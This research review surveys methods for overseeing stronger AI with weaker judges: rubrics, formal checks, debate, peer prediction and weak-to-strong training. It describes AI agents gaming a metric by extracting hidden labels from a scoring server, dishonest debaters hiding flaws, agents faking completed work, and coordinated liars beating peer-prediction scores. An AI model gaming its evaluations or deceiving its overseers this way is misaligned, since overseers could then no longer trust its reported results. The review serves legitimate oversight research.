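A judge that uses a checklist seems to make fewer mistakes when it considers one item at a time. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether responses met criteria such as a required format, length or tone. The judges reasoned in writing before each verdict. Qwen2.5-32B had a balanced accuracy of 77% when it judged each criterion in a separate call and 70% when it judged the whole checklist at once. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 82% and 70%.

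The choice of test cases probably exaggerates this advantage of 7 to 12 points. Pan and colleagues had four strong models judge whole checklists, and kept only the criteria on which the four did not all agree. The reference labels also came from models that judged each criterion separately. When two people labelled a sample of 160 cases, their labels matched the reference labels 85% of the time.

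Weak judges struggled even with single criteria. On the easier cases, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had balanced accuracies of about 64% and 65%, although the newer Qwen3-8B reached 82%. Even a judge that recognises a met criterion 77% of the time may be too unreliable for a combined verdict. If its errors are independent, it will pass an answer that meets all five criteria on a list only 27% of the time. The real pass rate is probably higher, because ordinary criteria should be easier than the ones tested.

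Checklists also help some judges more than others. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six different ways for eight judges, most of them small. Each judge evaluated every case ten times and used the checklist only where its verdicts were inconsistent. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose the better of two answers, but in none when they scored single answers. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

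The result for scoring is hard to interpret because the human experts who supplied the correct scores often disagreed. The judges also filled in the whole checklist at once and then formed their own overall verdict, so they may have lost the benefit of considering each item separately.

A small model's written verdicts can also fail to reflect what the model has detected. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers to science questions, with 6 to 11 criteria per question. Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.44, while a linear probe trained to read the verdict from the same model's internal activity reached 0.84.

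They then used a probe on this model to reward a larger, four-billion-parameter model during training. The larger model's average rubric score rose from 0.23 to 0.64 out of 1. When an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts provided the reward instead, the score reached 0.59 and the judging took more than ten times as long.

A judge smaller than the generator therefore provided a useful reward, but the standard came from GPT-4o, which had labelled the probe's training examples and also graded the final answers. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can reproduce a stronger judge's verdicts on single criteria with little compute, but weaker evidence that it can oversee a stronger model when no stronger judge is available.

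Xie and colleagues combined the verdicts into a weighted average instead of requiring the answer to meet every criterion. One false "No" then lowers the reward slightly but doesn't fail the whole answer. However, an answer with a fatal error can still earn a high reward if it meets enough minor criteria.

### Knowing what belongs on the list

A judge may be able to apply a criterion but unable to come up with it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities using 1,147 pairs of answers. They selected difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with one that human experts wrote after seeing only the user's request.

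| Judge | Correct with no rubric | Correct with its own rubric | Correct with a human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric was right 13 points more often than the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro with its own. Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap, as GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

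In one case, a user asked for code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric was based on a literal reading of the request, and it required a particular software library that the user had never mentioned. A judge following the model's rubric rejected an answer that was honest about covering only some cases and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover them all.

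Even with human rubrics, most judges were wrong at least 15% of the time, sometimes because they noted that an answer failed an essential criterion but preferred it anyway for its clearer explanation.

Having a model review a rubric can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues started with a human-written rubric that passed 97% of correct security reports, then asked Opus to look for gaps and ambiguities in it over four rounds. In two separate attempts, the revised rubrics passed only 6% and 11% of correct reports, mainly because Opus had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness.

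A different rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus removed this question from nearly every environment, in one case because it was "vague". Before the revisions, the rubric caught every report that left out a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. Afterwards, it caught 25% of them in one attempt and 8% in the other.

A few correct labels helped much more. Given 36 reports marked only "pass" or "fail", Opus revised its rubric, which then passed more than 80% of correct reports, up from 5.6%. The choice of judge made little difference, since the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, matched Sonnet's on at least 97% of individual checks.

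This is encouraging for weak judges, as long as somebody can supply a good rubric or correct labels. People can often do so for work they could not produce themselves. For example, a customer who can't program can still list what a program must do. But if nobody has thought of the most important way an answer can fail, the rubric won't cover it.

### Leaving the combination to a solver

A judge can also have the right criteria, answer each one correctly and still combine the answers badly. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to prevent this by never asking the language model for an overall verdict. Their system judges the work of AI agents in four steps:

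1. A language model breaks the user's instructions into small factual questions.
2. A program reads the answers from the agent's records where it can. The language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the relevant part of the records for each.
3. The system writes the facts and the rules connecting them in Dafny, a programming language designed for verifying software.
4. An automatic solver called Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy every rule.

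In the paper's example, a user has $800 for a trip to Paris and says that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver confirms that the trip is within budget but rejects the dates.

The example also contains an error that the solver cannot detect. The formal rule only requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, so it would accept one starting on 18 March. That would break the user's instruction and leave them with nowhere to stay for two nights.

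In one test, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged one another on whether they had faked their work, for example by creating a false file when they could not complete a task. As the agents grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the accuracy of ordinary judging methods fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. The formal method's accuracy stayed above 90%, even when the smallest model judged the largest.

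This covers one family of models and one kind of failure. On two other benchmarks, where Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, the formal method was right 72–84% of the time about safety and 64–82% of the time about complicated bookings and orders. A vote among three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, determined which answers counted as correct in these tests.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the gain to formal proof, because judges that wrote their own checks in Python improved less. But once the system has established the facts, a correct Python program can also determine that 750 is less than 800, without a formal proof. The gain may therefore come more from extracting small facts carefully. Most of the remaining errors arose when the language model broke down the instructions or extracted the facts.

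### Flaws that nobody can find

In all these methods, someone who looks at the faulty part may see that it is wrong, but this is not much use if the argument is huge and nobody knows where to look. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how an argument that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out once every step is simple enough for a person to check.

One proposed solution was recursive debate. A debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The judge sees only one path through the argument and relies on the opponent to choose the claims that lead to any flaw.

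In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a large argument with only a few faulty steps, without either side knowing which ones. This is called an obfuscated argument.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding any, and finding them may be practically impossible. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If the debaters halve the range ten times, an opponent who guesses each time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up in the range that contains the factor.

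The judge cannot reject every argument that the opponent says may contain a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step that the judge could check is sound. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust the argument about factors, since factoring is obviously difficult. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

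They also describe a general recipe for these arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the claim is true and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater will eventually have assumed enough false but plausible claims to support it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

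### Betting on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgment settles the bet.

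Suppose exactly one of an argument's ten claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it wins 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since the claim is true nine times out of ten, the prover gains nothing on average. An honest prover who knows that all ten claims are true would win 0.1 on every such bet.

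The estimator therefore only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot improve on. It can learn these by practising against the prover and adjusting its estimates whenever the prover's bets expose a consistent error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this takes an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. That amount grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so each split must produce only a few parts.

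A dishonest estimator can try to exploit the same rules. If all ten claims are true, it can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 away from the truth on each claim, so an honest prover has little to win.

For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers requires a condition called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if

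P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ · ε

whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors depend on one another.

If a conclusion requires all of 20 steps to be right, ρ is 20. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time, because a different step might fail each time. Now suppose the conclusion is that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related.

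The protocol compensates for the estimator's small errors on individual claims by multiplying the stakes by ρ each round. With d levels of splitting and a stake of 1 in the final round, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to win at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For five levels, this is 1/64 if ρ is 2, but 1/64,000,000 if ρ is 20. Making the estimator accurate enough to deny a dishonest prover a gain that small would require an enormous amount of computation.

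An honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim it might have to defend, and people must judge the final claims correctly. If the prover has no stable way to split a true argument, the protocol may reject that argument. A dishonest prover still can't gain on average from an unstable argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The original proof had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

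Some kinds of work are more likely to meet this condition than others. A mathematical proof usually fails if any essential step fails, so splitting it into its steps is unstable. A scientific conclusion supported by many lines of evidence is more likely to be stable. But those lines may share a false assumption, like the ten papers on scheming, so stability is reassuring only if each line is unlikely to be wrong.

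## Can an answer be scored without anyone judging it?

Even when debaters bet on small claims, a person has to judge the last claim. Two methods from early 2026 score an answer without judging whether it is good. They measure whether it helps another model either solve similar problems or predict what others will say.

### Whether a solution helps with similar problems

Son and colleagues score an AI-written solution by how often a solver that has read it gets related problems right, a measure they call consequence-based utility. Mathematicians have applied the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis. For more than a century, they derived results that hold if the hypothesis is true, and the coherence of these results was a reason to take it seriously.

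To test the method, mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems and up to two variants of each. They aimed to make the variants slightly easier than the original, and straightforward for anyone who had understood it. The leading models tested failed on 38 of the 70 problems. Each problem came with ten solutions. Its author wrote one, and models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the other nine, of which four were correct and five were wrong. Four open models then scored every solution in two ways, with 64 runs each. They gave it a mark from 1 to 10, and they used it to attempt the variants.

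| Model | Top-scored solution is correct: judging | Top-scored solution is correct: utility | Correct solution outscores a wrong one: judging | Correct solution outscores a wrong one: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

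Choosing at random would be right half the time. GPT-OSS-20B is the most relevant case for oversight because it is weaker than the models that wrote the solutions. Utility made it much better at ranking the solutions but only slightly better at picking a correct one. The best reward model picked a correct solution 65.4% of the time. Two reward models specialised in mathematics did worse than chance, though they scored each solution only once.

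Utility scoring's advantage over judging was largest on the hardest problems. As problems got harder, the judges' scores for correct and wrong solutions moved much closer together, while the utility scores for the two stayed apart. Judges also undervalued the mathematicians' own solutions, which were often terse. GPT-OSS-120B scored the mathematician's solution above the average wrong one for 49% of problems when judging, and for 83% when solving.

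Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average as a judge but below average by utility. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 31% relied on a named result without stating or proving it. A judge may mistake such gaps for expert brevity, but a solver learns little from them. For Qwen3-235B, combining the two kinds of score worked best. A simple classifier identified correct solutions 67% of the time from the judge's scores, 73% from utility and 80% from both.

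### Finding suitable problems

Son and colleagues paid authors about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. They admit that getting variants from experts can be nearly as hard as getting the answer to the original problem.

They therefore tried two automatic methods: building related problems from earlier papers and having Gemini 3 Pro write them. GPT-OSS-20B's top-scored solution was correct 79% of the time with the first method and 72% with the second, compared with 43% and 45% when it judged the solutions itself. This evidence is weaker because the answers to the related problems came from agreement among three models, and because a model judge decided which solutions were correct.

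The related problems must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. If it gets a problem right 98% of the time, or only 1%, whichever solution it has read, its score will be about the same after a good solution as after a bad one. On a set of easier contest problems, judging ranked a correct solution first 94% of the time, compared with 86% for utility. A developer would have to adjust the problems to each solver, so Son and colleagues recommend the method mainly for a few difficult, high-stakes problems.

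### When a wrong solution is useful

A solution can be wrong and still show the right method. In the problem about the algebraic structure of type D8, the correct total is 11,504. If the derivation in a solution was correct but the total was miscopied as 11,405, the solver could still apply the method to type E7 and get the right answer. The wrong solution would then get a high score.

This did not happen often in the experiment. Depending on the solver, 8% to 14% of wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem, while the two Qwen judges rated 53% of them above average. But utility missed many correct solutions. With Qwen3-235B as the solver, only 52% of the correct model-written solutions scored above average, compared with 90% when the same model judged them.

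A mistake that all the models share should not help a solution in this test, because mathematicians wrote the answers to the related problems, and a solver that copied the mistake would get those problems wrong. In the automatic version, three models supply the answers. If they share a misconception, it becomes part of the answer key, and solutions containing it score higher. Son and colleagues did not test this case, or solutions that several models had coordinated.

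### Predicting what another model will say

Peer prediction needs no answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward honest feedback that nobody can check. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) applied a similar idea to language models, scoring an answer by how much information it shared with a peer's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train models.

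Several models answer the same question, and another model, the predictor, helps to score them. The predictor can be far smaller than the others. To score Alice's answer using Bob's, the method works as follows:

1. The predictor reads a few earlier questions with Alice's and Bob's answers, then the new question with Alice's answer.
2. The program records the probability that the predictor gives to Bob's actual answer.
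3. The program repeats this with all of Alice's answers removed.
4. Alice's score is ln P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − ln P(Bob's answer).

Suppose the predictor gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% without Alice's answer. If her answer raises this to 50%, she scores ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If her answer is misleading and lowers it to 10%, she scores −0.69. The program adds up these scores over all the other models, and over all the predictors if there are several.

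### Why honesty pays, and when

In a simple example, Alice and Bob answer yes-or-no questions where "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time. Each privately reaches the right answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 68% of questions. A predictor calibrated to these rates gives each of Bob's possible answers a probability of 50% before reading Alice's answer, and then raises the probability of the answer she gave to 68%. Alice scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when Bob agrees with her and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when he does not.

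| What Alice reports, if Bob is honest | How often Bob agrees | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Her real answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of her real answer | 32% | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the other models are all honest, no model can raise its average score by changing its own strategy, so honesty is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. This is because an honest model's average score depends on its mutual information with the others, which measures how much one answer reveals about another, and disguising an answer can never increase that information.

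The theorem assumes that each model knows only its own private answer, which it can report or disguise. All the models must also agree on how likely each combination of private answers is, and the predictor must report its probabilities honestly.

Other equilibria can yield equally high scores. If Alice and Bob both reversed their answers, they would still agree 68% of the time. A predictor that had learned this pattern would give them the same scores as before, although most of their answers would now be wrong.

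A second theorem allows the models to have different beliefs, as long as they come from the same population and the differences are limited. Honesty is then nearly optimal, with at most ε to gain from lying, with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of answering models and predictors are both at least

(16K/ε) · ln(K/ε + N/δ)

N is the number of possible answers, and K limits both how far the models' beliefs differ and how strongly one answer can predict another. With K = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 720 answering models and as many predictors. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four answering models and one predictor, so the formula can't be used to support its results.

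### Weak predictors and strong liars

For that experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size of the Llama model. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the scores of a judge with seven billion parameters did. However, three of the four models that supplied the answers were honest, so an honest answer usually had other honest answers to predict.

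In a separate evaluation, the researchers told some models to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the answering models got larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when the answering models were more than 100 times larger. Ordinary judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge.

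This is surprising, since a weaker judge usually makes worse judgments. Qiu and colleagues explain it by comparing the predictor to a juror hearing an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so a truthful informant helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of harm. The difference between the two informants' scores is therefore larger when the juror is weak.

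The pattern has exceptions. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on only 44% of questions when Qwen2.5-3B was the predictor for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but on 81% when Qwen2.5-7B was the predictor for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A developer would still need some questions with known answers to find out which predictor works.

### When the models share a mistake

Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false. Suppose Alice and Bob both learned from the same unreliable source, so their answers always match, and the predictor doesn't know the source. Once the predictor learns that they always agree, seeing Alice's answer raises the probability it assigns to Bob's from 50% to 100%. Alice's score is then ln 2, or 0.69, about ten times her score when the two models were independent and usually right.

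Models share many mistakes, including when they are pooled as verifiers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that ten model judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and found stronger dependence among highly accurate judges, even from different companies.

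Qiu and colleagues' results also show that an honest answer and a correct one can score differently. With a predictor of half a billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a predictor of seven billion parameters it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score slightly lower. A judge of the same size achieved 0.24. Across fields, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could be another reason for the poor results in general knowledge.

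The researchers also varied the number of liars among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single liar scored lower than the honest models, but liars scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when half the group lied, but the results were mixed when three of the four did. Even then, a liar would generally have raised its own score by answering honestly. The liars had the same instructions but had not agreed on what to say, so liars that deliberately coordinated could probably do better than these did.

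### Cheap agreement and spot checks

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that coordination is a problem for a broad class of schemes. Suppose students grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length is easy to see. Students who all grade by length will agree with one another, perhaps more than if they had read the essays. A scheme that uses only the grades, with no prior knowledge of how they should vary, cannot distinguish the two kinds of agreement, so it cannot guarantee that honest grading always earns the highest reward. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues avoids this result by assuming that each model has only one piece of information to report.

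Newer versions of the method resist cruder tricks. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two answers describe the same source, rather than which answer is better. When they altered summaries by changing the case of letters or adding meaningless text, this question identified unreliable answers better than judging did. But they concede that a model could still raise its score by adding details that others are likely to mention, whether or not those details are useful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found that model judges agreed well with human ratings but were easy to manipulate, while scores based on shared information were much harder to manipulate. Their theory assumes that two answers are independent once the task is fixed, an assumption that a shared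 misconception would violate.

Scoring answers by predictability can also favour the wrong property, even when the model isn't trying to cheat. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several methods that use few or no labels could identify factually correct statements. Most sorted the statements by political leaning instead, which nobody would have noticed without true labels.

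To fix this, Gao and colleagues have a trusted person evaluate a random share of the items and reward agreement with that person. Suppose a student would give up 0.1 points to avoid the effort of grading carefully, and careful grading earns 0.5 points more than grading by length when a teacher checks the essay. Careful grading is then worth the effort if the teacher checks at least 20% of essays. Surprisingly, using peer prediction to reward students for unchecked essays, instead of giving them a fixed reward, never reduces the number of checks needed and often increases it.

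Nobody could carry out these checks on work beyond every expert's ability. Developers could check easier questions instead, but a model that could identify the checkable questions would have an incentive to be accurate only on those.

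## Does a strong model correct its weak teacher's errors or copy them?

A judge's mistakes do less harm if a model trained on its verdicts is more accurate than the verdicts themselves. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong students usually beat their weak teachers, but simple training on the teacher's labels often closed only a small part of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Researchers have since looked for better ways to use a weak teacher, in one case by having AI agents run the search.

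### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents had no direct access to the true labels. They submitted the student's answers to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as one trained on true labels.

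The student's tasks were also reformulated as evaluations. On the chat task it chose the better of two replies, and on the mathematics and programming tasks it decided whether a given solution was correct. A high PGR therefore means that the student became better at judging, not necessarily at writing replies or proofs. Each test also included material unlike the training data. For example, a student trained to check solutions to easy and medium programming problems also had to check solutions to harder ones.

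Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison between human and AI researchers is uneven, because the people worked far fewer hours and used only known methods. Still, the agents' result shows that the earlier methods had left most of the student's ability unused.

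The researchers then applied two of the agents' best chat methods to the other tasks, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

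### Swapping the replies

The most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail reached a PGR of 0.93 on the chat task. It relies on the fact that the better of two replies is still better when they appear in the opposite order:

1. A probe reads the student's internal activity for each pair of replies in both orders. Without using any labels, it looks for a pattern that gives the same winner both times. The probe can't tell whether the pattern picks out the better or the worse reply, so the program chooses the reading that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
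2. The program compares the probe's verdicts with the teacher's labels. Pairs on which they agree get more weight, especially if either is confident, and pairs on which they disagree get very little.
3. The student trains once on a sample of pairs drawn according to these weights, seeing each pair in both orders.
4. The program makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the directions that make its verdicts on 200 unlabelled pairs more confident and more consistent.
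5. The program repeats all this with 16 random starting points and combines the resulting verdicts, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The score in step 4 is the average over the pairs of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and q is the same probability after the replies are swapped. If the student gives 0.9 to reply A when A comes first and 0.1 to reply B when B comes first, the pair scores 0.8. If it gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first, the pair scores 0.16. A student that always answers 0.5 is consistent but scores 0 because it never favors either reply.

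The teacher only determines which way to read the probe and supplies labels for one short round of training. Step 4 uses no labels. This surprisingly small role supports the view that the strong model already has most of the knowledge. However, step 4 can reward a consistent but wrong rule, such as always choosing the longer reply. The method presumably worked because the most prominent consistent pattern in this student was close to real quality. On other data, that pattern might be something else, such as the political leaning that misled the methods Canavan and colleagues tested.

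### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of pair and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs. The chance that A is better is then

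(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

so the corrected label favours A. If the student had no opinion and gave A a 50% chance, the result would be 40% and the teacher's choice would stand.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which replies people find helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They explain that the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 50% case. They had asked it to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. The fuller account shows that this was not the agents' most effective method, although Anthropic's summary calls it that. The trial is weak evidence against the best method, but it shows that success on two small models may not carry over to a large one.

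### Scores that the agents got by other means

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those results:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It told the student to accept that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents worked out which model had probably written each solution and which models were usually right. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions.
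- Agents recovered true labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
- Agents tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test material that differed from the training data, so testing on that material did not reveal the problem.

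Even an honest agent benefited from true labels, because it could submit as often as it liked and keep whatever scored best. The 0.97 therefore shows only that a good way of using this teacher exists and that a search guided by true labels can find it. Nobody can compute a PGR for work beyond every expert's ability, so developers would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and then rely on it where the answers are unknown. The results on mathematics and code are the closest test of that plan, and they range from nearly complete success to making the student worse.

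### Labels the teacher is sure of

A simpler approach is to learn mainly from the labels in which the weak teacher is confident. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of a set of human preferences, then had it label the rest. The small models had 125 million or 500 million parameters, and the students had between 1.3 and 14 billion. Each label counted in proportion to

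weight = 2σ(d) − 1

where d is the difference between the small model's scores for the two answers and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so a clear preference can count about 15 times as much as a near-tie.

The researchers measured how often a separate reward model scored a student's answers higher than those the student gave before preference training. Across four datasets, a student with seven billion parameters averaged 70.6% when trained on weighted weak labels and 65.1% when trained on human labels for every pair, even though the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs.

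One explanation is that human labels contain many close calls and individual quirks, while a small model learns only patterns that recur across many labels. The weighting also removes most of the close calls. But the human labels all counted equally, so some of the advantage may come from focusing on clear cases, which developers could also do with human labels. The reward model that scored the results might also share simple biases with the small teacher, such as favoring longer answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

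Weighting also helped less for larger students. On one set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved on unweighted weak labels by 7.5 points for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, but did 0.8 points worse for one with 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues point out that larger models start out better and so have less room to improve, but oversight still needs methods that keep working as the student moves further ahead of its teacher.

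A teacher's confidence is also least reliable on unfamiliar material. *Trust Functions* cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the data change.

### When the preferences change

A reward model has to judge conversations unlike the ones it learned from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models trained on a weaker model's labels can do this. It used three collections of human preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, each with its own prompts and labelling rules. A teacher with one or two billion parameters labelled pairs from one collection, and a student with eight billion learned from those labels. The study then tested both models on all three helpfulness collections or all three harmlessness collections, depending on which kind the teacher had labelled.

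A student's gain over its teacher on the collection it learned from was a poor guide to its gain on other collections. One Llama student that learned from UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that collection, 5.8 points on a second and 0.6 points on the third.

The results are less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. Students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels did better than their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on a new collection. They fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling, but weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of that. The rest would have remained even with true labels from the original collection, because it came from learning one group's preferences and applying them to another's.

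Le and colleagues reduced the loss from weak labels to about 0.2 points by penalising the student when training moved its internal representation of a reply far from where it started. The Llama student that had gained only 0.6 points on the third collection gained 4.4 with the penalty. The penalty seems to work by preserving what the strong model had already learned, and a heavier penalty did worse because the student could then learn less from the labels. The penalty did not always help, and one Qwen student still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on a new collection.

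### Learning from two poor answers

In all these experiments the teacher judges answers that someone else wrote. The teacher can also write the answers itself, but this seems less promising if the student already writes better ones. Geng and colleagues proposed that the teacher's answers can still be useful in pairs, and tested this.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. In imitation, the student learns to make a given answer more likely. In preference training, it sees two answers and learns to make one more likely relative to the other. The researchers showed the difference in a small experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using the number of bold headings in an answer as its "quality" because they could count them exactly.

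| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer answers with 2 headings to answers with 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

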